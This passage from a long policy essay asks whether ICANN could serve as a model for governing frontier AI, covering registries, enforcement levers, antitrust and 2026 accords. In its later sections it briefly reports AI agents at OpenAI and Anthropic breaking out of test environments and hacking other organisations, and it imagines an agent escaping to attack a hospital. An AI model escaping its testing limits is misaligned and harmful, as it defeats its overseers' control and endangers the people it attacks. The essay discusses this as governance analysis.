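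The first attempt failed in June 2025, when the receiver annulled the election after a dispute over votes cast under powers of attorney on behalf of member companies. Cloud Innovation then called for the court to wind AFRINIC up. In September 2025, members elected eight directors, giving the registry a full board for the first time in about three years.

Existing addresses kept working throughout, because networks do not need AFRINIC's daily help to use them. But if the registry had closed, it might have become unclear who held which addresses, and African networks would have had nowhere to get new ones.

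ICANN had little formal power to help. The 2001 rules for recognising address registries, known as ICP-2, set requirements for a new registry, such as having the support of networks in its region and treating them impartially. They contain no procedure for dealing with a registry that later stops meeting those requirements. ICANN wrote to the receiver about the conduct of the June 2025 election and warned that it might review whether AFRINIC still complied with ICP-2. It also sought to take part in the winding-up case. These steps put pressure on the receiver, but the court in Mauritius made the main decisions.

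That court's orders helped to paralyse AFRINIC, but its receiver eventually gave the registry a board again. Only a national court had the authority to do either. The .org sale was similar, in that California's attorney general had a power that ICANN's participants lacked.

The address registries began rewriting ICP-2 after the receivership started and published two drafts in 2025. The new rules would apply to existing registries as well as new ones. They would require regular audits and arrangements to keep services running in an emergency, and would set out a procedure for withdrawing recognition, involving both ICANN and the other registries. The emergency arrangements are probably the most useful addition. Withdrawing recognition would harm the networks that depend on a failing registry unless another organisation was ready to take over its records. Even then, a local court could order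 the old registry not to hand them over.

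## Arguments over ICANN as a model for frontier AI

Several writers have looked to ICANN for ideas about governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but almost none would copy it whole. Some want to adopt its broad participation, and others prefer the way private bodies write the internet's technical standards. A few would use domain names to make AI services accountable. Critics reply that AI's starting conditions are too different, or that governments need the final say.

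### Participation as the lesson

Konstantinos Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, made the simplest case for borrowing from internet governance. Komaitis, who worked at the Internet Society for almost ten years, thinks neither states nor companies alone can answer the questions AI raises. He wants developing countries involved from the start, to avoid repeating the gap in internet access. He also wants to include civil society groups, which remind states of their human rights duties and companies of their users' freedoms. But he does not explain who would decide after hearing from everyone, which Milton Mueller considers the most important question about ICANN.

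Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who sat on ICANN's Board from 2013 to 2015, would keep the multistakeholder approach but thinks AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance", where engineers could safely run daily operations. He made this argument to the UN in April 2026 and published it in CircleID as *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. He sees two big differences between AI and the early internet. The early internet's risks mostly concerned network security, while AI's are also political. AI systems can also act with little human control, as when a weapon uses face recognition to identify people to kill.

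Kleinwächter was contributing to preparations for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva that July. The first round of online consultations drew 368 requests to speak, and the UN received more than 1,500 written contributions. Commenting, however, gives people less influence than the votes that some ICANN participants have.

### Mok and Bekele on capture

Charles Mok thinks ICANN cannot be the model for AI, although he is a trustee of the Internet Society and serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published in CircleID in early 2026, he argued that ICANN benefited from good timing, but also from engineers who had spent years debating how to run the system, the need for domain names to be unique, and people's desire for a single internet. Hardly anyone wants a single AI, and most governments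 would like more suppliers to choose from, or their own systems suited to their languages and cultures.

Mok also objects that AI governance starts with "heavy 'corporate capture'". In his view, US policy helps companies get their way, Chinese policy brings companies under state control, and neither leaves room for civil society. He would still like AI governance to share power more widely and make decisions from the bottom up, but he admits he does not know how to get there.

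The contrast with ICANN's beginnings is less sharp than Mok suggests. ICANN also faced a powerful company, Network Solutions, from the start, but it had the US government's leverage on its side. Mok's description of US policy implies that AI governance would lack that help.

Sophia Bekele, whose company won its case over .africa but not the domain, replied on CircleID. She thought Mok was holding ICANN up as a potential model and brushing aside its critics. Citing cases in which claimants won at independent review but got little for it, she argued that an institution for AI would need to:

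- examine misconduct throughout the organisation, and not only the decisions of its board
- prevent procedural rules from blocking a hearing, as happened when she tried to sue ICANN
- keep evidence of misconduct public even when no court will hear the case
- give developing countries a part in writing the rules

Mok answered on March 7, 2026 that Bekele had misread him. He had been replying to someone else's article about aligning internet and AI governance, and his answer to whether ICANN could be the model was "no". He accepted her examples but said that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning, which AI governance had not. Five days later, Bekele thanked him for the clarification and stood by her evidence.

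They also disagreed about the AI summit in New Delhi that February. Bekele saw its declaration, which had 88 signatories, as a sign that developing countries wanted a say. Mok thought governments had said "a few nice things" without involving civil society enough.

After Mok corrected the record, the main remaining disagreement was over how much inclusion is worth without a way to change decisions. Most of the claimants in Bekele's cases were businesses seeking domains, so the cases do not settle whether civil society was merely decorative at ICANN, but they are better evidence about remedies. Someone harmed by an AI system would probably want a review body to change the decision that caused the harm, and ICANN's panels usually cannot do that.

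### ICANN and Ostrom's principles

Michael Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, views ICANN's structure more favourably. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and identified eight principles behind arrangements that last. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) presents ICANN and Maine's lobster fishery as successful examples of several of them. Harré thinks the two cases support using Ostrom's principles to design institutions for AI, though he does not propose an ICANN for AI.

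ICANN's record since 2016 is more mixed than his examples suggest:

| Principle | Harré's example at ICANN | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Formal groups with specific roles and authority | The bylaws define these roles in detail |
| People affected by rules help change them | Policy processes open to affected parties | Users have no vote on changes to the standard contracts |
| Monitoring | Open meetings and regular independent reviews | The Board postponed an overdue accountability review twice, then suspended the duty to start new ones |
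| Sanctions that grow with the offence | Community pressure, up to removing directors | Both of the ALAC's petitions failed to find a second supporter |

Harré seems to describe ICANN's design more than how people have used it. His example of sanctions is about disciplining ICANN's Board, but ICANN's treatment of registrars, from breach notices to loss of accreditation, fits the principle better.

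He explains why growing sanctions can work with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat:

1. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail. If both cheat, each serves two. If only one cheats, the cheat goes free and the other serves three.
2. Each player therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and they both end up with two years instead of one.
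3. Now add a penalty for cheating that rises with the player's number of past offences.
4. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cheating is worse than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

AI companies could face a similar choice if careful testing delayed their products and rivals skipped it. But the calculation holds only if someone can detect and penalize cheating. ICANN can do this with registrars because they need its accreditation. Nobody yet has similar control over access to frontier AI.

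### Private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo propose relying on private bodies to write standards for AI. (Alexander Mueller, of the University of Pennsylvania, is not the Milton Mueller who defends ICANN.) The standards would be detailed specifications that companies choose to adopt, such as a test of a model's security or a common format for reporting its flaws to the developer.

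Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" approach because they think no ideal one exists. The ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these goals conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people who know most about a technology often have interests that differ from the public's. They therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and think private standards are better.

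Much of their argument relies on competition. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the IETF and formed the World Wide Web Consortium to write standards for the web. A flawed government rule, by contrast, binds everyone until the government changes it.

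This is closer to how the IETF works than to how ICANN does. Registries cannot opt out of ICANN's consensus policies or switch to a competitor.

Competition also works best when the people choosing a standard suffer if it is bad. Users notice slow Wi-Fi, but if a weak safety test allows the release of a model that helps criminals attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who did not choose the test. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards could lead to a race to the bottom and that industry could capture the bodies that write them, but they think good institutional design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

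People who work on internet governance have raised a more basic doubt about whether the will to govern AI exists. At an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, Alejandro Pisanty asked why companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves". William Drake questioned whether there was real demand for international AI governance, since a problem can exist without anyone being willing to act on it. Both remarks appear in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025).

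ICANN's rules on DNS abuse suggest a partial answer to Pisanty. Registries and registrars themselves asked for stricter duties, perhaps because these would also bind careless competitors, and AI developers might accept limits for the same reason. But that reason would not apply to a voluntary standard, which competitors could ignore.

### A registry for powerful models

Judit Bayer, an associate professor in Budapest, wants rules that would be harder for developers to ignore. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares four existing organisations. ICANN enforces its rules by contract, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers writes voluntary standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear activities and can refer problems to the UN, while the World Trade Organization can make binding rulings.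 Bayer finds that bodies that adapt quickly tend to lack the power to compel anyone, and that those with this power are often slow and politicised.

Her proposed organisation would combine features of all four. It would deal only with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, because she thinks countries disagree too much about subjects such as privacy and bias. The European Union would launch it. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation, but states could veto the basic standards (though not technical enforcement). An emergency team could meet within hours if a dangerous system appeared.

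Enforcement would work through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software sends requests to a model on its developer's servers:

1. A developer registers the API for a high-risk model and accepts the organisation's principles.
2. The API gets an address under .aiapi, a new top-level domain set up with ICANN, which shows customers that it has been certified.
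3. If the developer breaks the principles, the organisation can remove the API from the registry, revoke access keys or publicly list the developer as non-compliant.

The registry is the part most like ICANN, but removal from it would do less damage than removal from the root, because a developer removed from .aiapi could offer the same model at a .com address. Bayer recognises that companies could also use unregistered or copied APIs, or run a model only for their own use. She hopes the domain's reputation would still encourage most developers to comply. That might work if large customers refused to buy from unregistered developers.

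Bayer also worries about capture, and suggests rotating seats, appeals and public comment periods. ICANN already has similar safeguards, but thousands of critical comments did not stop the .com price increase in 2020, so an AI organisation would probably need stronger ones.

### Esther Dyson's case for .agent

Esther Dyson chaired ICANN from 1998 to 2000, and people have asked her whether it should be a model for AI. In *Know your .agent!*, Dyson (2026) calls her reaction "complicated". She advises the Agent Community Foundation, which hopes to run a new .agent domain, and she uses the essay to ask readers to join and fund it. She discloses this role at the start and says she is not involved for the money.

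Dyson's main doubt is that ICANN is "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator. It lets each registry decide most questions about who can hold a name and what they do with it. For example, anyone can buy a .org name, even though people associate the domain with nonprofits. She slightly understates ICANN's demands, since registrars do have to verify customers' contact details, but a working email address reveals little about who is responsible for a website. Dyson also stayed involved with the ALAC after stepping down and found that it struggled to interest ordinary users because domain names matter so little in their lives.

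Dyson thinks a registry could do more than ICANN does. She is concerned about AI agents, programs that act for someone, for example by negotiating with a seller. Prison or a fine cannot deter an agent, because it does not fear punishment and its owner can copy or change it. She would therefore tie each public-facing agent to a person or organisation that can be held responsible. She calls this "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

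Dyson also wants anyone who registers a .agent name to have liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine the agent closely, and she would trust the insurer's judgement more than a marketing firm's. Insurance would make names more expensive, but she considers this "good friction" because it would deter people who register agents carelessly.

Dyson does not want companies that depend on agents for their profits to write the rules. The foundation is independent of the largest AI developers but not of the industry, since its supporters include Hugging Face and Replit, which both have a commercial interest in AI. These companies may still want different rules than OpenAI or Google do, and supporting the foundation does not give them control over it.

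### The contest for .agent

The foundation's founder, Balázs Nemethi, filed its application on August 12, 2026, about forty minutes before the deadline. The fee was $227,000, according to Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, and Dyson expected the whole process to cost at least $500,000. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) says every name would belong to an identified person or organisation that accepts responsibility for its agents. Anyone dealing with an agent could check that it had such an owner, although the owner's identity might stay private unless someone had a good reason to know it.

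In October, ICANN revealed 13 applicants for .agent. They included OpenAI, Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* reported that .agent was the most contested name of the round. Some of the 13 may since have switched to another name. Across the round, 152 applications had done so by November 17.

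The foundation's best chance is ICANN's Community Priority Evaluation, which can put a community's application ahead of its rivals. An independent panel scores the application, which needs at least 12 of 16 points, according to Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle*. The foundation has almost 30,000 members, by Nemethi's count, but "agent" also commonly refers to people who sell houses or represent actors. If the application falls short, .agent could go to auction, and Dyson says the foundation could not afford to win one.

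Nemethi expects the community evaluation in 2027. Until March 16 of that year, anyone can submit comments for the evaluators to consider, and governments can issue early warnings, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*.

If the foundation wins, its promises could become part of its contract with ICANN, subject to ICANN's approval. ICANN would then have to enforce them, despite Dyson's doubts about it as a regulator. When ICANN's Board considered the .org sale, it counted a similar enforcement role against the deal.

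A .agent registry would also do little about frontier models. It could identify who is responsible for an agent without testing the model behind it, and a fraudster could choose a different domain. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, other groups are promoting their own ways to identify agents through the DNS, and domain companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Dyson accepts that .agent would address only one part of AI regulation. It still seems worth trying as a modest test of whether customers value accountability enough to look for it in a domain name.

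### Governments with the final say

Jianyun Huang, an international law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, would give governments the final authority that ICANN's founders denied them. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) sets out Huang's argument for basing it on a treaty:

1. A company can train a model in one country and offer it in another within seconds, so no state can regulate AI effectively alone.
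2. Separate national rules let developers move to the most lenient country, impose conflicting duties on international companies and leave some problems uncovered.
3. Expert bodies can recommend standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Campaigners have influence but no authority. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 call to pause the development of the most powerful models, for instance, but no regulation followed.
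4. A treaty can create binding duties, with ways to monitor compliance and settle disputes.

Huang would roughly reverse ICANN's arrangement. States would make the binding decisions, with equal standing in the organisation's main assembly. Specialists would draft safety standards, and affected communities, developers and governments would have an equal voice on an advisory council.

The legal argument is strong on the point that private bodies cannot bind states, but it does not show that states would agree on useful rules. Huang acknowledges that the IAEA's founding treaty took years to conclude and that its members often reach deadlock. To reduce the risk of delay and deadlock, governments would first sign a general convention, then add detailed protocols as they reached agreement.

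A bigger obstacle is that the United States does not want such an organisation. Kleinwächter reported on CircleID that the White House's Michael Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Other governments could create the organisation by treaty without the United States and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets. But the treaty would not bind the US government, and those governments would have no direct power over how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained models in the United States.

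## What an ICANN-style body for frontier AI would need

A private body would not need governments to agree on a treaty. ICANN began without one, and the White House that rejects global governance of AI is comfortable with companies policing themselves. But ICANN also had advantages that a private body for frontier AI would have to find or replace:

- Everyone on the internet needed the same root.
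- ICANN could refuse a contract to any company that wanted a new generic domain.
- Its mission was narrow.
- Many of the companies it bound gained from common rules.
- It could correct most of its mistakes.
- The US government backed it for eighteen years and then stepped back.

Frontier AI lacks the first of these and has the others only in part.

### AI has no root

Only one company can run .com, but competing companies can sell chatbots without needing to be listed in any registry. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, a longtime participant in internet governance groups, wrote that "AI has no root" and asked whether this made AI easier or harder to govern.

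Mark Datysgeld replied in the comments in February 2026 that it made control much harder. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can retrain and run it without permission. Copies of many models are already on hard drives around the world. Datysgeld thought a home computer with a good graphics card could run them for many legal and illegal tasks, and that governments could do little about it without controlling everyone's devices.

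This is convincing for models whose weights are public. But many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, and a body that could influence those developers would have some control over the frontier until someone published a model with the same abilities. Datysgeld noted that open models were quickly catching up with earlier generations of closed ones. A rule for closed models might therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months. A delay could still be useful, for example if it gave hospitals time to fix their software before criminals had a model that could attack it.

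Datysgeld pointed out that the single root also made capture of the DNS possible, since nobody could go elsewhere. AI has no such root, so if developers captured a private AI body, governments and customers could stop relying on it and set up another. But a developer that disliked a strict body could leave just as easily.

### Chips as a substitute

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks advanced chips could give AI regulators a hold like the one ICANN gets from the root. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues roughly as follows:

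1. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. At many steps in the supply chain only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.
2. The data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies.
3. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. Regulators can use the amount of computation as a rough guide and look more closely at any model above a threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.
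4. Governments could let only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips to cross the threshold.
5. Auditors could check for secret training. One proposal is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared model.

Control over chip sales would be stronger in one respect than ICANN's control over registries, because it could stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. But chips keep working after they are sold, so a developer that broke the rules would still have its data centre. The regulator could only deny it the next generation of chips or send inspectors, whereas ICANN can remove a domain from the root.

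Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the computation a frontier model needs, or if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so limits on chips would do little to stop people from using stolen or published weights.

The bigger difficulty for a private body is that governments hold the power Belfield describes, because they can license data centres and control exports. Chip makers could agree among themselves to sell only to developers the body had certified, but they would lose sales, and rejected customers might sue them for organising a boycott. Governments can also reverse their policies. Belfield was building partly on a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, which President Trump revoked in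 January 2025.

### Cloud computing and insurance

A cloud company can cut off a developer's access to its computers at any time, so it could enforce a rule more quickly than a chip maker. This would work best on small developers. Google has its own data centres, and other large developers have built some or have close partnerships with the cloud companies that serve them. A cloud company that had invested billions of dollars in a developer would be reluctant to cut it off.

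Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that skipped a safety test, much as Esther Dyson wants them to scrutinise AI agents. But a rich developer could go without insurance unless the law or its customers required it. Insurers also price risks from past losses, which are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened. Such a catastrophe would also cost more than any policy could pay.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

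Another substitute is access to markets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave them to regulate companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them.

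A country could lose its certificate if it failed to enforce the bans. Trager and colleagues think this would reverse the usual problem with international sanctions, where each country hopes that others will bear the cost, because countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. They borrowed parts of the design from international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. National regulators would deal with developers directly, which should reduce the risk of foreign inspectors learning the developers' secrets.

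The scheme could start with a small group of countries, but their combined market would have to be large enough that outsiders would care about losing access to it. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban American AI and the many products that companies make with its help. That might hurt the members more than it hurt American developers. Blocking an online AI service would be easier than banning products, because customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had been used to design a car part.

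This could plausibly give safety standards some force, but it would put governments in charge. Private experts could sit on the organisation's board and help write the standards, while states would decide who could trade.

The European Union already uses market access on its own to enforce its AI rules. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company could avoid a private body's powers by refusing to sign a contract, but it cannot avoid the Commission's that way if it wants European customers.

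The first test of them may come soon. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission said only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers had questioned whether the Act covered the incidents. Public regulators can therefore also have trouble regulating what developers do before release.

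### Narrow missions and lasting mistakes

ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating website content, which has kept it out of many political fights. A body that judges whether an AI model is safe has to examine the model's outputs and actions, so it could not exclude content in the same way. It could still limit itself to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Keeping to that limit would be hard once governments and campaigners wanted it to deal with bias, jobs or copyright as well.

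The body would also have less room for error. If IANA's staff entered the wrong server for .br, they could correct the root zone, and most resolvers would drop the old answer within two days. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but this does not undo a cyberattack the model has already helped with, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

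ICANN has been able to rely on reviews that begin after a decision and take years. An AI body would need to prevent the worst mistakes, and sometimes to act before a model is released. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

### What the companies would gain, and what they may agree

AI developers, like registrars, could gain from rules that also bind careless competitors. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

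Six days later, four people who paid for chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies in a federal court in California, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that antitrust law forbids the companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026).

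Public replies to a rival's essay seem weak evidence of a binding agreement. The suit matters more for a future private body, which would exist to get competitors to accept common limits. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that Amodei had seen the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the work did not have to wait for one.

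ICANN has faced antitrust claims too, and has won more than it has lost:

- Verisign included an antitrust claim in its 2004 suit over Site Finder. The court dismissed the claim because Verisign had not adequately alleged that its competitors controlled ICANN's Board. The judge was Howard Matz, who later sat on the .amazon panel.
- In *Manwin v. ICM Registry* (2012), a case about .xxx, another judge let part of the claim against ICANN proceed. He held that antitrust law could apply to ICANN even though it is a nonprofit. The case ended before trial.
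- In *name.space v. ICANN* (2015), a company that wanted to run many top-level domains complained about the rules and the application fee for the 2012 round. An appeals court found no plausible conspiracy and noted that ICANN did not itself compete as a registry or registrar.

These cases suggest that a private AI body would be safer if independent directors made its final decisions and the body sold no AI of its own. Keeping prices off the agenda, as ICANN's picket fence does, would also help. But even an independent board would take a risk by telling rivals when they could release their products. A shared method for testing models would probably be much easier to defend, because each company could still decide what to build and when to sell it.

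Some of the rules AI developers are discussing would deliberately hold back their products. The first domain registries did not face quite the same difficulty, because ICANN's rules mostly concerned how they ran a service that everyone wanted to expand.

### A state that backs the body

The US government prefers private leadership for AI, as it did for the root in 1998. On September 29, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.)

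The companies promised internal controls, independent outside auditors, and committees of their own directors to examine the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Trump summarized the accord by saying, "They're going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

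This political support gives the proposed committee nothing to withhold from a developer that ignores the accord. The developer would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. By contrast, everyone at ICANN knew that NTIA could move the IANA work to another operator.

Other governments have tried a broader agreement. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, started with six governments and ten companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It remained open to others, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, with Sakana AI no longer among them.

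Developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose known risks, to be able to shut their models down, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording leaves them a lot of room to refuse. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and it sets no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

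Google and Meta signed the White House accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Neither document brings the leading American and Chinese developers under the same rules.

The United States could give up its role at ICANN partly because checking paperwork for the root zone had little military or commercial value. Governments that see frontier AI as important to their armies and economies would probably find it much harder to let a private body oversee it without interfering.

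### A release test, step by step

Suppose a private body for AI copies ICANN's procedures. In one voting house, developers hold six votes and an independent appointee holds one. In the other, businesses that use AI, researchers and civil society groups together hold thirteen. A proposed rule would bar developers from releasing a model until an outside tester has found that it gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

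1. **Drafting.** A working group open to everyone writes the rule. Developers can delay it by arguing over which test to use and whether giving a model to fifty selected customers counts as a release. Some of these questions would be perfectly reasonable. But developers could pay experts to pursue them full time, and models would keep coming out while the group worked.
2. **Voting.** All thirteen members of the second house vote for the rule. It also needs four of the seven votes in the developers' house, so four developers can block it by voting no or abstaining.
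3. **Government advice.** If the rule passes, governments may advise the board to apply the test earlier, before staff use the model inside the company. A developer can ask its own government to object. One objection is enough to end consensus, and the board can then reject the advice by a simple majority without having to negotiate.
4. **Contract.** The rule binds only developers that have signed a contract with the body. A developer can refuse to sign, or sign and later leave, and still sell its model on its own website. It could also insist from the start that release dates stay outside the body's policies, as prices do at ICANN.
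5. **Sanction.** If a developer that has signed releases an untested model, the body sends a breach notice and eventually withdraws its accreditation. Unless customers or suppliers care about accreditation, the developer can carry on. If it has published the weights, even a penalty that ruins the company will not remove the model from other people's computers.
6. **Review.** A developer whose model fails the test can ask independent panellists to suspend the result, saying that a delay would do irreparable harm to its business. If they agree, it can release the model while the case continues. If they refuse, the model may be out of date before they rule. A member of the public who thinks the body passed a dangerous model could also bring a case if the model had harmed them. But winning would not get the model withdrawn.

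Control over chips or markets would make it harder to leave at the fourth and fifth steps. It would not weaken the developers' veto at the second step, and might make that veto more valuable because everyone would have to follow the rules it shaped.

When people at ICANN fail to agree, the old contract terms continue, so registrars who like them can wait. A law could discourage such delay in frontier AI by banning the release of any model above Belfield's threshold without a certificate, while letting the private body design the test. Developers that blocked every test could not release these models, which would give them a strong reason to agree on one. They would also have a reason to choose an easy test, so the government would need the power to reject it.

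That arrangement resembles the last years of NTIA's oversight, when private groups drafted the plan and the government could reject it. Belfield would go further and let regulators decide on each high-risk release, with private experts only advising them. Regulators could also ask for more tests, further training or extra safeguards.

### The best case for a private-led body

Defenders of a private body can reply that this example assigns it the wrong task. Mueller and Yoo point out that people close to a technology can see problems early and revise a standard quickly, and that companies in many countries can adopt it without a treaty. The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption also helps the case for a private body, since even a new law with large fines may have missed something important.

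A private body could begin by assigning identifiers to AI incidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and attacks a hospital. The developer, the hospital and a cloud company each send a report to a different regulator, and researchers later count three incidents. If the reports had carried the same number from a single register, the researchers could have seen that they described the same attack. Software security has had a similar system since 1999, when the American nonprofit MITRE began numbering publicly known flaws.

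This task is much closer to what IANA does. Identifiers have to be unique, which is a practical reason to share one list. Staff can correct a mistaken entry, and recording what happened does not restrict anyone's products. Developers might save money by sending the same report to several regulators.

Test formats are a similar case. Two laboratories can report that a model "passed" a biology test after asking different questions and allowing different numbers of attempts. A common format would require them to state the model's version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the score. According to Government.nl, signatories of the Paris Call have already agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and see value in a common way to classify incidents.

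Even these jobs involve power. If developers defined "incident" to exclude anything that happened inside their own offices, the public might never hear about an agent that nearly escaped. Many of ICANN's arguments about DNS abuse have also been about what counts as abuse. Users and independent researchers would need votes on the definitions, and regulators would probably have to require unwilling companies to report.

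This is a strong case for a private register and private test formats, but not for letting developers decide whether their own models are safe to release.

### What would settle the matter

The outside audits in the White House accord could provide the best early evidence of whether voluntary rules work. If an auditor finds that a developer's controls have failed, and the developer delays a valuable model without a legal order, the rules will have worked even when they were expensive to follow. If developers release such models anyway, or choose auditors that never find anything wrong, that would strongly suggest voluntary rules are not enough. To tell, outsiders would need to see what the auditors tested and what the company did next.

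It would also help to know whether anyone who provides a service that developers need will withhold it from untested developers. A single large cloud company or insurer doing so would be better evidence than any number of signatures on a declaration. A court ruling on the subscribers' suit could show how far companies can act together without a waiver.

The test of the public alternative is whether the Commission can restrict a model that a major developer wants to sell, and whether the developer then fixes the model or leaves Europe. If freely available models match each new model's abilities within a few months, neither a private body nor a regulator will gain much by controlling releases. Both might do better to prepare hospitals, banks and laboratories for what the freely available models can do.
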